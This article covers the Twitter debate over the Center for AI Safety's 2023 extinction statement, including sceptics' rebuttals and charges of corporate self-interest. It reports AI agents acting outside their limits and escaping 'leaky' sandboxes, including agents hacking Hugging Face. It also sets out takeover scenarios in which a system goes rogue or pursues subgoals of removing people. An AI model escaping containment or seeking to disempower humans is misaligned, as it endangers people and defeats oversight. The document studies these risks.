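# Twitter reaction to the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk, May 2023

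## The statement and how its signers presented it on Twitter

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a small nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement on the risk of human extinction from artificial intelligence. More than 350 researchers, executives and other public figures had signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Within hours people were arguing about it on Twitter (renamed X that July). Supporters saw the statement as an overdue admission. Critics said that the danger was not real or not near, that the statement served the companies whose heads had signed it, or that it distracted from harm AI was already causing.

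### Six months of warnings

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, exactly six months before the statement. Millions of people began using chatbots that winter, and warnings soon followed.

The "pause letter" of March 2023 was the first to reach a wide public. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangers from powerful technologies, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for six months. Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed, including Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Few of them worked at the leading laboratories. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who signed it, told a Senate hearing that he had taken the letter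 "spiritually not literally", and CIO Dive reported that he was not sure anyone needed to pause that particular project. Fortune (2025) noted two and a half years later that no major AI company had paused.

In May Hinton left Google so that he could talk freely about AI's possible harms. He said he had thought machines that could outthink people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but no longer thought so. That same month Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic met President Biden and Vice President Harris to discuss regulation. Altman then told a Senate subcommittee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong" and asked for government intervention. A week before the statement, he and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed an international body for AI modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

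People who followed the news closely already knew that Hinton and Altman were worried. The news on 30 May was that they said so together, with several hundred others, and used the word "extinction".

Some later writers conflate the May statement with the March open letter. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate generative AI, calls both "the Pause letters". The May statement did not call for a pause, which largely explains why the two lists of signatories look so different.

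### One sentence and its omissions

The Center for AI Safety's 22-word *Statement on AI Risk* reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..."

"Extinction" in the statement means the death of all humans. It is narrower than "existential risk", a term common among people who study these dangers, which also covers outcomes that humanity survives but never recovers from. The statement gives no probability or date, does not describe how an AI system might kill everyone, and proposes no law, treaty or research programme. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that it also did not specify who should be responsible for mitigating the risk. On Twitter, Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission, complained that the statement said little.

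He had a point, and the economist Garett Jones, who called the sentence careful and well written, agreed with him about the facts. Jones observed that cutting a small risk in half already counts as "mitigating" it. Someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a hundred could honestly sign alongside someone who put it at nine in ten. Both accept that the chance is large enough to deserve serious public effort. Plenty of people denied that claim that week, but it is much weaker than "AI will probably kill us".

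David Krueger, a machine learning professor then at the University of Cambridge, suggested a single sentence instead of a longer letter because more people could agree on it. Dan Hendrycks, who founded CAIS after a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley (TIME), gave the press the same explanation. He told the New York Times that CAIS had not wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because a long list dilutes the message (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). The experts he had in mind disagreed about which dangers were worst and what to do about them, but shared a general worry. He also told Fortune that in a longer text "people might object to small details" (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*).

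Sam Altman and Eliezer Yudkowsky both signed the May statement, though both had objected to the earlier pause letter. Altman had found the letter too crude. Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, had refused to sign it because he thought a six-month pause was far too short. Worley (2023), in *Statement on AI Risk*, singled out Yudkowsky's signature as notable and praised "short, narrow, to-the-point consensus-building mechanisms like this". Twitter user George McGowan argued that the sentence was only as strong as the least worried important signer would allow. If he was right, most signers were more worried than the wording suggests, but the list of names doesn't show by how much.

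### "Common knowledge"

CAIS wrote in a short preamble on its page that people found it "difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks. It intended the statement to make this easier and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously.

In game theory, a fact is common knowledge in a group when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. Suppose that half the professors in a department worry about extinction, but each of them believes the rest would find the worry foolish. None of them speaks, and the silence strengthens that belief. Private reassurance from a friend or two changes little, because the others still don't know that their colleagues share the worry. A public list of names can break the pattern at once, because each professor sees who agrees and sees that all the others can see it too.

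Hendrycks and Krueger, who helped organise the statement, both described a field in which people were reluctant to discuss extinction risk openly. Hendrycks told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such fears only in private, and that even within AI people wrongly thought only "a handful of doomers" were worried. Krueger told a committee of the Canadian parliament that he had gone to study under Bengio already afraid of extinction and hoping to hear good reasons not to be. He said he found that nobody was really thinking about it, that the subject was taboo, and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. Some of the relief on Twitter fits this account. Cate Hall posted that she was "flooded with love and gratitude" for friends who had worked on the problem for a decade while others mocked or ignored them.

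These people had a stake in the claim, since the whole project depended on there being hidden agreement to reveal. The list of signers is better evidence, because several hundred people signed, many of them professors with nothing obvious to gain. But CAIS did not publish how many people it asked or how many declined, so the list does not show whether the signers were a large part of the field or a small and distinguished one.

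Krueger's views have since gone far beyond his sentence. In *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026), he called for a global shutdown of advanced AI development, which many of his co-signers would not have signed, and he wrote that he wished the world had listened in 2023.

### The release

CAIS first showed the sentence to a few well-known experts, including Hinton. It then reached several of the large AI laboratories, where, Roose reported, some employees also signed. The order probably mattered, because a company researcher who might have hesitated to sign first could now add their name below Hinton's.

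According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), CAIS confirmed signatures by email or personal contact. This was slow, and people who signed around the time of the release complained that their names had not appeared. A helper replied that a team was checking new ones as fast as it could. The published list was still long and varied. It included people who wrote the standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning, US congressman Ted Lieu, Bill Gates, a former president of Estonia, professors at Chinese universities, and the singer Grimes. Musk and Wozniak were not on it that day, nor was anyone from Meta's leadership.

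The press release, the New York Times story and the Twitter posts appeared on Tuesday 30 May. DW reported that CAIS had timed the release to coincide with a meeting of the US-EU Trade and Technology Council in Sweden. No other account of the release confirms this, and the press release does not mention the meeting.

The CAIS account, @ai_risks, posted the statement on Twitter, and Hendrycks followed with a thread of six posts. He credited Krueger with the proposal and compared the signers to atomic scientists "issuing warnings about the very technologies they've created", a quotation that reached a much wider audience through CNN (2023). He also anticipated the complaint about present harms and answered it with "yes/and". The press release included a longer version of the comparison and a line from J. Robert Oppenheimer.

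Many readers were baffled that people would warn against a technology they were building, and the comparison helps explain why they might. It is weaker as an argument about the danger. Before 1945, nuclear physicists could calculate roughly how a bomb would release its energy, but the signers in 2023 had no agreed account of how AI would cause extinction, and the organisers had deliberately not asked them for one.

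The press release's headline, which put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", was also stronger than the text people had signed. The statement only makes the three dangers joint priorities, and a person can think a government should work on all of them without thinking them equally large or likely. Most of the public learned of the statement from headlines, so this difference had consequences, particularly for one signer.

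### What the signers said they meant

With so little in the sentence itself, the posts around it had to carry the reasons, and the reasons differed a good deal.

Hassabis wrote that he had worked on AI all his life because of what it could do for science and medicine. He added that, as with any transformative technology, one should apply the precautionary principle and "build & deploy it with exceptional care". Shane Legg, his co-founder at DeepMind, also presented the statement as a matter of care with a powerful technology. On this reading, the mildest on offer, the signers should keep building AI carefully, which is more or less what both would have said they were already doing.

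Ian Goodfellow, a DeepMind scientist and co-author of the textbook *Deep Learning*, gave a more technical reason. He worried that robustness was lagging behind capability. A system is robust if it keeps working properly when its inputs are unfamiliar or someone is trying to trick it. Goodfellow had done some of the best-known work on "adversarial examples", inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a model go badly wrong, so he knew how hard the problem was to solve. If models become more powerful every year but only slightly harder to fool, each failure can do more damage than the last, even if the models have no goals of their own. This argument does not establish that the damage could ever amount to extinction.

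Others focused more on who had signed than on the mechanism. William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, stressed the admission by the companies' chief executives. Peter Hartree called it unprecedented for a CEO to say that his company's activities "might kill everyone", and said three had just done so. The statement does not mention any company, so Hartree's reading goes beyond the text, but it is a natural inference when a signer runs a laboratory that aims to build the most capable systems it can. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, was pleased that the concern was "going mainstream". His institute had published the pause letter two months earlier, and the letter had drawn a good deal of ridicule.

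Liron Shapira, a technology entrepreneur, went further than the chief executives and said that AI development should stop if the danger was that serious. He also announced that "the era of character assassination is over", but such attacks continued. The AI researcher Noam Brown spoke of the risk of an arms race.

Hassabis and Shapira drew incompatible conclusions from the statement. The organisers wanted people who disagreed in this way to agree on one question. But because of such disagreement, nobody could quote the statement as expert support for a particular policy, whether a pause, a licensing system or business as usual with more testing.

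Outside Twitter, the environmentalist Bill McKibben told Meyer he had signed because the world had ignored warnings about the climate 35 years before, and he hoped "that we might actually address one of these challenges" in time.

### A signer who did not believe in the extinction

Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, wrote on Twitter that sceptics kept taking "extinction" for a figure of speech, and that at some point the other side must answer, "no, I really actually mean literal extinction." However, at least one person who signed the statement did not mean the word literally.

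Bruce Schneier, one of the best-known writers on computer security, signed the statement. Two days after its release, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that the press coverage had surprised him. "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction", he said. He thought it posed a risk comparable to pandemics and nuclear war, worth taking seriously but no cause for panic, and had taken the statement to mean this. He had paid little attention to the word "extinction", put the three dangers "in the same bucket", and thought that spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics was a very low bar. He ended by telling himself not to sign group statements.

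Schneier's careless reading is weak evidence of how other signers understood the statement. Most of them presumably noticed the word "extinction", and no wave of retractions followed. But his mistake was easy to make, even for someone who reads documents closely for a living, because the statement compares AI risk to pandemics and nuclear war. Few people think either of those would kill every human, so anyone who judges the risk from AI by that comparison will imagine something terrible but survivable. The list made it common knowledge that these people had signed, but it didn't show what each of them believed about extinction.

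### Politicians respond

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, shared the statement from his own account and added that his government was "looking very carefully" at it. He said he had spoken to AI companies about "guardrails" the week before, had raised the subject at the G7, and would raise it again on his coming visit to the United States. He did not repeat the word "extinction". He used the statement to support his existing approach of safe development through international cooperation, and he criticised neither the companies nor their plans.

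The Center for AI Safety reprinted Sunak's words in its newsletter a week later as a sign that policymakers were paying attention. It also pointed to the White House, where the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, had laughed a few months earlier when a reporter asked about extinction. Asked about the statement, she replied soberly that to seize the opportunities of AI, "we must first mitigate its risks." The newsletter also cited a federal research plan that called for work on the "existential risk" from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. The tone had clearly changed, but the statement was only partly responsible, since the government had published the plan a week before the statement came out.

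### What survives of the posts

Most of the posts from that day that are still easy to find survive because somebody selected them. Techmeme, a news site that gathers notable posts under each technology headline, kept one selection. Reporters quoted a few more, and newsletter writers, who often had a side in the argument, collected others. All of them favoured accounts that readers would recognise, such as those of laboratory heads, professors, Sunak and the US senator Ed Markey. A graduate student with two hundred followers was very unlikely to be picked, even if their opinion was typical.

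Such a record shows which arguments people made and who made them, but not how opinion on Twitter divided or whether the mockery outweighed the praise. That would require a count of posts about the statement, or of the views they received, and searches found neither. *Visualizing the Evolution of Twitter (X.com) Conversations* (2024) used software to score the sentiment of tweets from the two weeks before and after the pause letter was publicized on 28 March 2023, but its collection stops on 12 April, seven weeks before the statement was released.

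There is no view count for May 2023, but there are counts for some later warnings. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, gives 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's post on resigning from OpenAI in May 2024 and more than 100 million for Jacob Coxon's post on leaving Anthropic in September 2026.

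## The argument over whether the danger is real

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio signed the statement. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, posted a rebuttal on Twitter the same day. So did Andrew Ng, who had helped start the Google Brain research team and the online education company Coursera. Both were experts in AI, and they gave quite different reasons for doubting the danger.

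### LeCun's case for waiting

LeCun wrote that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it did not exist. He thought that until somebody had a basic design for even "dog-level AI", it was too early to discuss the safety of anything smarter.

LeCun's comparison between AI and a dog was about dealing with the physical world. Chatbots could already pass law exams, but he believed that AI would need a different design from theirs before it could judge a jump or find its way round a fence as a dog can.

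His argument combines two facts about 2023 with the principle that nobody can make a machine safe without knowing how it will work, and it depends mostly on that principle. The facts were hard to dispute at the time, but the absence of superhuman AI is weak support by itself, since governments also prepare for flu strains that have not appeared yet.

The natural reply is that safeguards need lead time, so safety work should not have to wait for a design even if both of LeCun's facts are true. Engineers must know how a reactor works before they can build its shutdown system, but people can write laws, train inspectors and negotiate over who may build reactors without that knowledge, and this work takes years. Suppose it takes ten years, and a dangerous system arrives five years after the first workable design. Safeguards started when the design appeared would be five years late. If the interval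 were thirty years, waiting would do little harm. LeCun's argument therefore also depends on progress being slow once a design exists, which he did not argue in his post, though he has elsewhere.

### Ng's case for speed

Ng disagreed with the signers and thought AI would reduce existential risk. The risks that came to his mind were the next pandemic, climate change and another asteroid, and he expected AI to be a key part of the answer to them. He concluded that anyone who wanted humanity to last another thousand years should want AI to go faster.

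David Deutsch, the Oxford physicist who pioneered quantum computing, supported him. Deutsch has long argued that people can solve any problem the laws of physics allow them to solve, provided they learn enough. On that view, slowing the growth of knowledge is itself dangerous.

The journalist Robert Wright objected that the problems on Ng's list were failures of political cooperation. He is most convincing on climate change, where governments have known for decades what to cut but have struggled to agree on who should cut it. But a faster vaccine helps in a pandemic even when governments disagree, and finding an asteroid depends mostly on telescopes.

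Ng's argument has a larger gap than the one Wright found. Even if AI helps with all of these problems, going faster makes humanity safer only if AI adds less danger than it removes, and the signers worried that it might not. Speed also matters less for some of these threats. Asteroids big enough to end humanity, for example, hit the Earth so rarely that a ten-year delay would add almost nothing to the risk. Ng put the point more carefully in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, which he submitted to a US Senate forum. There he asked analysts to count the dangers that AI reduces alongside those it creates, a request few of the signers would have objected to.

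### The missing mechanism

Some critics objected to comparing AI to nuclear weapons. In the Senate statement, Ng called the comparison "highly questionable" because AI helps people make better decisions, while nuclear weapons blow up cities. This is a little unfair, since the Center for AI Safety's statement only listed both dangers as priorities, but he was right that it gave no reasons for the comparison.

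Blake Richards works on neuroscience and AI at McGill University and at Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded. He objected to the statement in a Twitter thread, and later set out his case at length with Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie in an essay, *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. The essay argues that one species usually wipes out another by hunting it, taking its resources or ruining its habitat. It adds that AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a system clever enough to threaten humanity should also notice that it needs us, just as we need plants for oxygen.

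Richards made an argument about mechanism, which most of that day's posts did not. It relies on machines needing human labor, so it holds only until robots can run the power stations and chip factories. Richards, like LeCun, is therefore partly making a claim about timing. The argument also does little to rule out harm from an AI system that is powerful but short-sighted, or from one that obeys a person who wants to do harm.

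In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published on the day of the statement, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued that the people who control a technology are the greater risk. A reader could accept this and still fear a catastrophe, but want quite different safeguards against it.

### "I don't get it"

The following Monday, Ng asked the other side to explain its position, which few people in the argument did. In a video posted on Twitter, he said he was "struggling to see" how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction, Fox Business reported in *Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng argues AI poses no 'meaningful risk'*. He asked his followers for their thoughts and for the names of people he should talk to.

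In his letter *Existential Risk?* (2023), published in his newsletter The Batch, Ng repeated the request and promised to report what he learned. He said he had great respect for Bengio and Hinton and felt an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind. He also cited the investor Marc Andreessen, who had argued that every new technology sets off a moral panic. People once feared that elevators would cause brain fever. Lists of past panics are biased, however, because no one would be left to add a technology that killed everyone.

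Ng then recorded a conversation with Hinton and posted it on Twitter. Analytics India Magazine described its two main topics in *Geoffrey Hinton Raises Concerns Over Profit-Driven AI Development, Urges Caution*. Ng and Hinton wanted AI researchers to reach a consensus on the main threats, as climate scientists had on warming, because otherwise politicians could pick whichever expert suited them. They also discussed whether chatbots understand what they are saying. Hinton thought they do, because predicting the next word well requires a model to build up features of meaning and work out how they interact. Neither topic covered how a capable AI system could cause human extinction, which Ng had asked about.

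At Halloween, Andrew Ng reported what he had heard from the people he consulted about AI risk. His article in The Batch, *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, said they worried that someone would use AI to make a bioweapon, or that AI would drive humans extinct without noticing, as humans have done to other species. Ng found these arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific" and thought they amounted to "it could happen". He wrote that he could not disprove them, just as he could not prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens here to wipe us out. That month, he, LeCun, Hinton and Hassabis were also arguing about one another's motives.

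In his Senate statement Ng went further and offered a number. He broke an AI takeover into steps and gave each a probability:

- A leading AI system goes rogue and adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 1 in 1,000.
- Other leading systems fail to notice and stop it: less than 1 in 100.
- The rogue system gains the means to kill everyone: less than 1 in 100.

Multiplying these gives 1 in 10 million over a century. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and asked for more rigorous work, so the figure is not a firm estimate. The method is still useful because it lets readers identify which of his assumptions they disagree with.

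Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. If a top system has adopted a murderous goal, safety methods have probably failed more widely, and rival systems trained in similar ways may share the fault. If the second and third steps then each have a 1 in 10 chance, the total rises a hundredfold, to 1 in 100,000. The calculation also covers only takeover. Ng discussed bioweapons separately, comparing AI's help with them to ChatGPT's advice on winning an Olympic medal, but he gave no number for that risk.

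Hinton has since explained more fully why a system might go rogue. In an interview reported by Ma (2026) in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, he said that AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people". A subgoal is something a system pursues because it helps with its assigned task. Almost any large task goes better if the system keeps running and has more resources, and people who can switch it off stand in the way. This explanation is more specific than "it could happen", but it mainly addresses the first of Ng's steps. A sceptic can still ask how a system that wanted to get rid of people would do it.

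### How small a chance is small enough?

Even an unlikely disaster could deserve to be the "global priority" that the statement calls for. If AI has a 1% chance of killing all of the roughly 8 billion people alive, the expected loss is 80 million deaths, about the toll of the Second World War. Cutting the chance to 0.9% would save 8 million lives in expectation, not counting future generations.

Ng rejects the 1% figure and puts the chance of AI extinction at 1 in 10 million. At that probability, the expected loss is 800 deaths over a hundred years, and AI extinction doesn't belong on a list with pandemics. LeCun's objection applies even if the chance is much larger. If nobody knows what a dangerous system will look like, nobody can yet reduce the chance from 1% to 0.9%.

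Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argues that critics like these have taken on a heavier burden of proof than they realise. Huw Price is a Cambridge philosopher who co-founded the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he is not neutral. He holds that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms apply this principle when they treat many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home someone who is having one is so much worse.

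Price uses the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven, to ask how much risk is acceptable. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the actual risk nearer 1 in 100. Price argues that the standard should be far stricter when 8 billion people are at risk. Commercial aviation has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, which he calculates as roughly one accident per 10 million flights. He treats this rate as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that could cause human extinction.

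Price's limit and Ng's estimate are the same number. This is partly luck, since one is a risk per flight and the other a risk per century, but it means that even a small chance that Ng is wrong would put his estimate far above the limit. If he is 99% sure of his analysis and gives a 1% chance to the view of a worried colleague who puts extinction at 10%, his overall estimate should be about 1 in 1,000. That is ten thousand times higher than before, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that he is wrong.

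An old objection to reasoning like this is known as Pascal's mugging. If a tiny chance of a vast harm always outweighs other concerns, anyone can demand anything by describing a large enough harm. Price accepts that this is a fair worry but answers that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Ng doubts those probabilities. He quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on how vivid images lead people to overestimate rare disasters, and he sees no reason to think AI scientists are immune. The hardest question between them is probably whether an expert's worry counts as evidence when the expert can't explain how the disaster would happen.

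Price is right that, by almost any estimate anyone has offered, the danger deserves serious study. This claim is weaker than the Center's statement, because a government can study a risk seriously without ranking it beside nuclear war. Ng comes close to accepting the weaker claim. His statement to the Senate asked Congress to fund government agencies to develop realistic scenarios for AI catastrophes and estimate how likely each one is.

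### Where optimists and pessimists part

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to find the source of disagreement about extinction risk from AI by using language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI between 2018 and March 2026. They collected 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. They then paired pessimistic conclusions with optimistic ones. In 82% of the pairs, the two conclusions contradicted each other, and for these they looked for the claims underlying the contradiction.

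About 40% of the root disagreements were about causes, such as whether a system that people design would ever have a drive to harm them. Another 26% were about forecasts, 19% about current facts, and 11% about values. Facts made up a larger share, 39%, of the premises the speakers gave.

One of the pairs was LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent machine. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about whether AI capability will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a world full of well-behaved AI systems could recover from a catastrophic failure. If they agreed about gradual progress, four of their other disagreements would disappear. In his post of 30 May, LeCun relies on gradual progress without stating it, because waiting for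 a design makes sense only if the danger develops slowly after that.

One host chose all these guests, and people who accept a three-hour interview about AI may not argue like everyone else. Language models also did most of the sorting. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they checked, but their review tested how well the models extracted arguments more than how well they classified disagreements. Koçak and colleagues point to an earlier project that found the same pattern. Opposing experts in that project spent months in structured discussion, and hardly anyone changed their mind.

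### LeCun's premise in late 2026

AI has changed a great deal since LeCun wrote that there was no design for dog-level AI. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on real paid freelance projects and measured how often their work was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent did so in 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its new model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

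*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, a 2026 test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, is closer to LeCun's comparison with a dog than freelance computer work is. General-purpose language models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. A dog is still far more reliable on its feet, and a simulation is easier for a robot than a real kitchen. LeCun can fairly say that nobody has matched an animal's grasp of the physical world, but it is much harder to say that there is nothing yet to make safe.

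LeCun's own recent remarks suggest that he no longer says it. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The headline's "zero concerns" referred to a series of incidents in which AI agents had acted outside their limits, including one in July when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable". He said that the agents had done what people asked and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed".

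On 12 October 2026, Yann LeCun told an audience in Seoul that AI taking over the world was science fiction, as 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said current AI was not clever enough to control humanity, and that no all-powerful system could suddenly appear because AI improves gradually across many fields. He also said it mostly reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development. That is a large exception, because AI research consists mostly of mathematics and software. He added that with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jet aircraft.

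In 2023 LeCun thought it was too early to discuss how to make advanced AI safe. He now discusses it readily and thinks it will be manageable. This newer position gives the signers more to argue with, since they can check whether the sandboxes improve.

Ng has changed his position less. On 17 September 2026 he told Bloomberg TV that warnings of extinction were "much more science fiction than science" (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). Constantin points out that the European Union's AI Act already treats loss of control as a risk for regulators to consider, in the same paragraph as the engineering failures Ng would rather they worked on.

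## The charge that the statement served the AI companies

Many people on Twitter asked who benefited from calling AI dangerous rather than whether it was dangerous. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a warning about the technology they were selling, and suspicious readers saw the warning as a business strategy.

The posts conflated three claims: that the companies wanted regulation to hold back their competitors, that fear of AI made their products sound impressive, and that the executives didn't believe what they had signed. Evidence for one claim may not support another, since an executive can be sincere and still profit from a licensing law.

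None of these charges settles whether AI could cause extinction. A firm that sells smoke alarms gains from people's fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. However, if an executive would have signed whether or not the danger was real, their signature is no evidence of it. This matters more for the statement than for most documents because it gave no argument and relied on who signed it.

### A licence as a barrier

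Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, and Anil Dash, a technology entrepreneur and writer, raised the possibility of regulatory capture, in which firms shape their own regulation to their advantage. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz complained that the funding of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) was opaque, and speculated that the campaign might be linked to executives' calls for regulation. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) gave Facebook as the precedent he had in mind, since the company had asked for regulation and so got a say when lawmakers wrote it. Two weeks before the statement, Altman had asked the Senate for an agency to license the most powerful AI systems.

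A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule also drives out competitors. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a licence requires safety tests, an outside audit and a team of lawyers, and that these cost $5 million a year whatever the size of the developer. A company with $1 billion in revenue would spend 0.5% of it on the licence. A start-up with $4 million in revenue could not afford it, and neither could a group of volunteers who give their model away, so both would drop out. If they would otherwise have taken 3% of the large company's sales, the company keeps $30 million and, after paying for the licence, is $25 million better off.

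Exempting small developers removes most of this advantage. If the law covers only developers who spend more than $100 million on training a model, the start-up and the volunteers carry on as before, and only the large company pays the $5 million. It would therefore be good evidence of capture if a company asked lawmakers for broad licences and resisted exemptions for small developers. OpenAI publicly did the opposite in May 2023, when Altman and two colleagues proposed an international body for AI and wrote that companies and open-source projects should be free to build less capable models without licences or audits.

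A law can hurt small developers even if it exempts them. Many of them build on large models that others release for free, and a company might stop releasing its model if it were held responsible for everything people did with it.

The large companies had a motive. In a memo that leaked that spring, a Google employee warned that open-source developers were catching up. According to DailyAI's quotation from the memo, the employee wrote that outsiders were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion.

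### Doom as advertising

Jeff Jarvis, a journalism professor, and Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, suspected that warning of extinction was a way to make the AI companies' products seem powerful. Weiss-Blatt had made the argument at length in April, in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, by comparing OpenAI with Facebook. In 2019, critics blamed manipulation on Facebook for Brexit and Trump's election. The journalist Joseph Bernstein pointed out that this alarm helped the company, because advertisers would love a machine that could persuade anyone of anything. Weiss-Blatt thought that alarm about superintelligence similarly appealed to OpenAI's investors and future employees.

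Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, extended the marketing claim to governments. In an essay for Undark, he suggested that American policymakers who believed AI was this powerful might decide they could not invest too little or regulate too much, in case China got there first. Calo knew many of the signers and thought most of them were genuinely afraid, so his version of the claim does not depend on anyone lying.

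One piece of evidence for the charge comes from DeepMind's early days. According to HeraldNet's *We should worry more about AI's creators than AI itself*, Hassabis and Legg talked openly about the existential threat when they first approached investors such as Peter Thiel, and they got the money. Such talk evidently doesn't frighten investors away. But by this account, the two founders already had these worries when DeepMind had nothing to sell to customers, so they did not invent them to advertise a chatbot.

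Much better evidence of this charge would be internal plans to use fear to sell products, or a jump in sales or investment that followed a warning and that a new product did not explain. ChatGPT had become one of the fastest-growing consumer products ever several months before Altman signed the statement, and it is hard to see how the word "extinction" helped sell it.

### "Then why don't you stop?"

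Three critics found the executives' position hard to believe: Brian Merchant, a technology columnist at the Los Angeles Times; Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's work on the ethics of its algorithms; and Steven Sinofsky, a former head of Windows at Microsoft. They argued that people who really thought their product might kill everyone would stop making it, which the companies had not done.

Most of the signers had no AI product to sell. Many were professors, and Hinton had left Google that month. Some academics do consult for AI companies or own shares in them, but the charge of insincerity is aimed at a few executives and the people who work for them.

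The defence of signatories who worked at AI companies is that one company stopping alone would not stop a race. Noam Brown gave the danger of a race as his reason for signing. In a hypothetical race between three equally matched laboratories, the chance of catastrophe might be 10% if all of them race, 9% if one drops out, and 1% if all three stop. A laboratory head who believes these figures would have to give up the company to remove one percentage point of risk, but would gladly accept a law that bound all three. That person can sign a warning and keep working at the laboratory without contradiction.

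Still, one percentage point of extinction risk is 80 million expected deaths. Even on these figures, someone who cared only about saving lives should leave the race unless their laboratory's presence makes it safer. So the reply about the race depends on each executive's belief that their company is more careful than whoever would replace it, and the heads of the three companies can hardly all be right about that.

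Altman did not always use the defence. Gideon Futerman, a student who protested outside Altman's talk in London on 24 May 2023, spoke to him afterwards. Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* that, according to Futerman, Altman had told the protesters that OpenAI was not a player in the race and that he didn't think anyone could stop the technology's development.

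### Belief instead of profit

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres have a different explanation for the executives' behaviour. Gebru is a computer scientist who lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language models. Torres is a philosopher who used to belong to one of the movements they criticise. They think many of the people who build advanced AI, and many of those who warn about it, share an ideology, which they call TESCREAL after the initials of its seven parts:

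- transhumanism, the wish to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind
- extropianism, an especially optimistic form of transhumanism from the 1990s
- singularitarianism, the expectation that machine intelligence will bring a sudden break in history
- cosmism, which looks forward to minds spreading through space
- rationalism, here meaning an online community devoted to better reasoning and long worried about AI
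- effective altruism, the effort to find out how to do the most good and then do it
- longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority.

Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, funders and a belief that artificial general intelligence will bring either utopia or ruin, and they trace the movements' roots to twentieth-century eugenics. On this account, an executive can sincerely fear AI and want to build it, because the same belief supports both. This explains DeepMind's founders better than the idea that they were bluffing.

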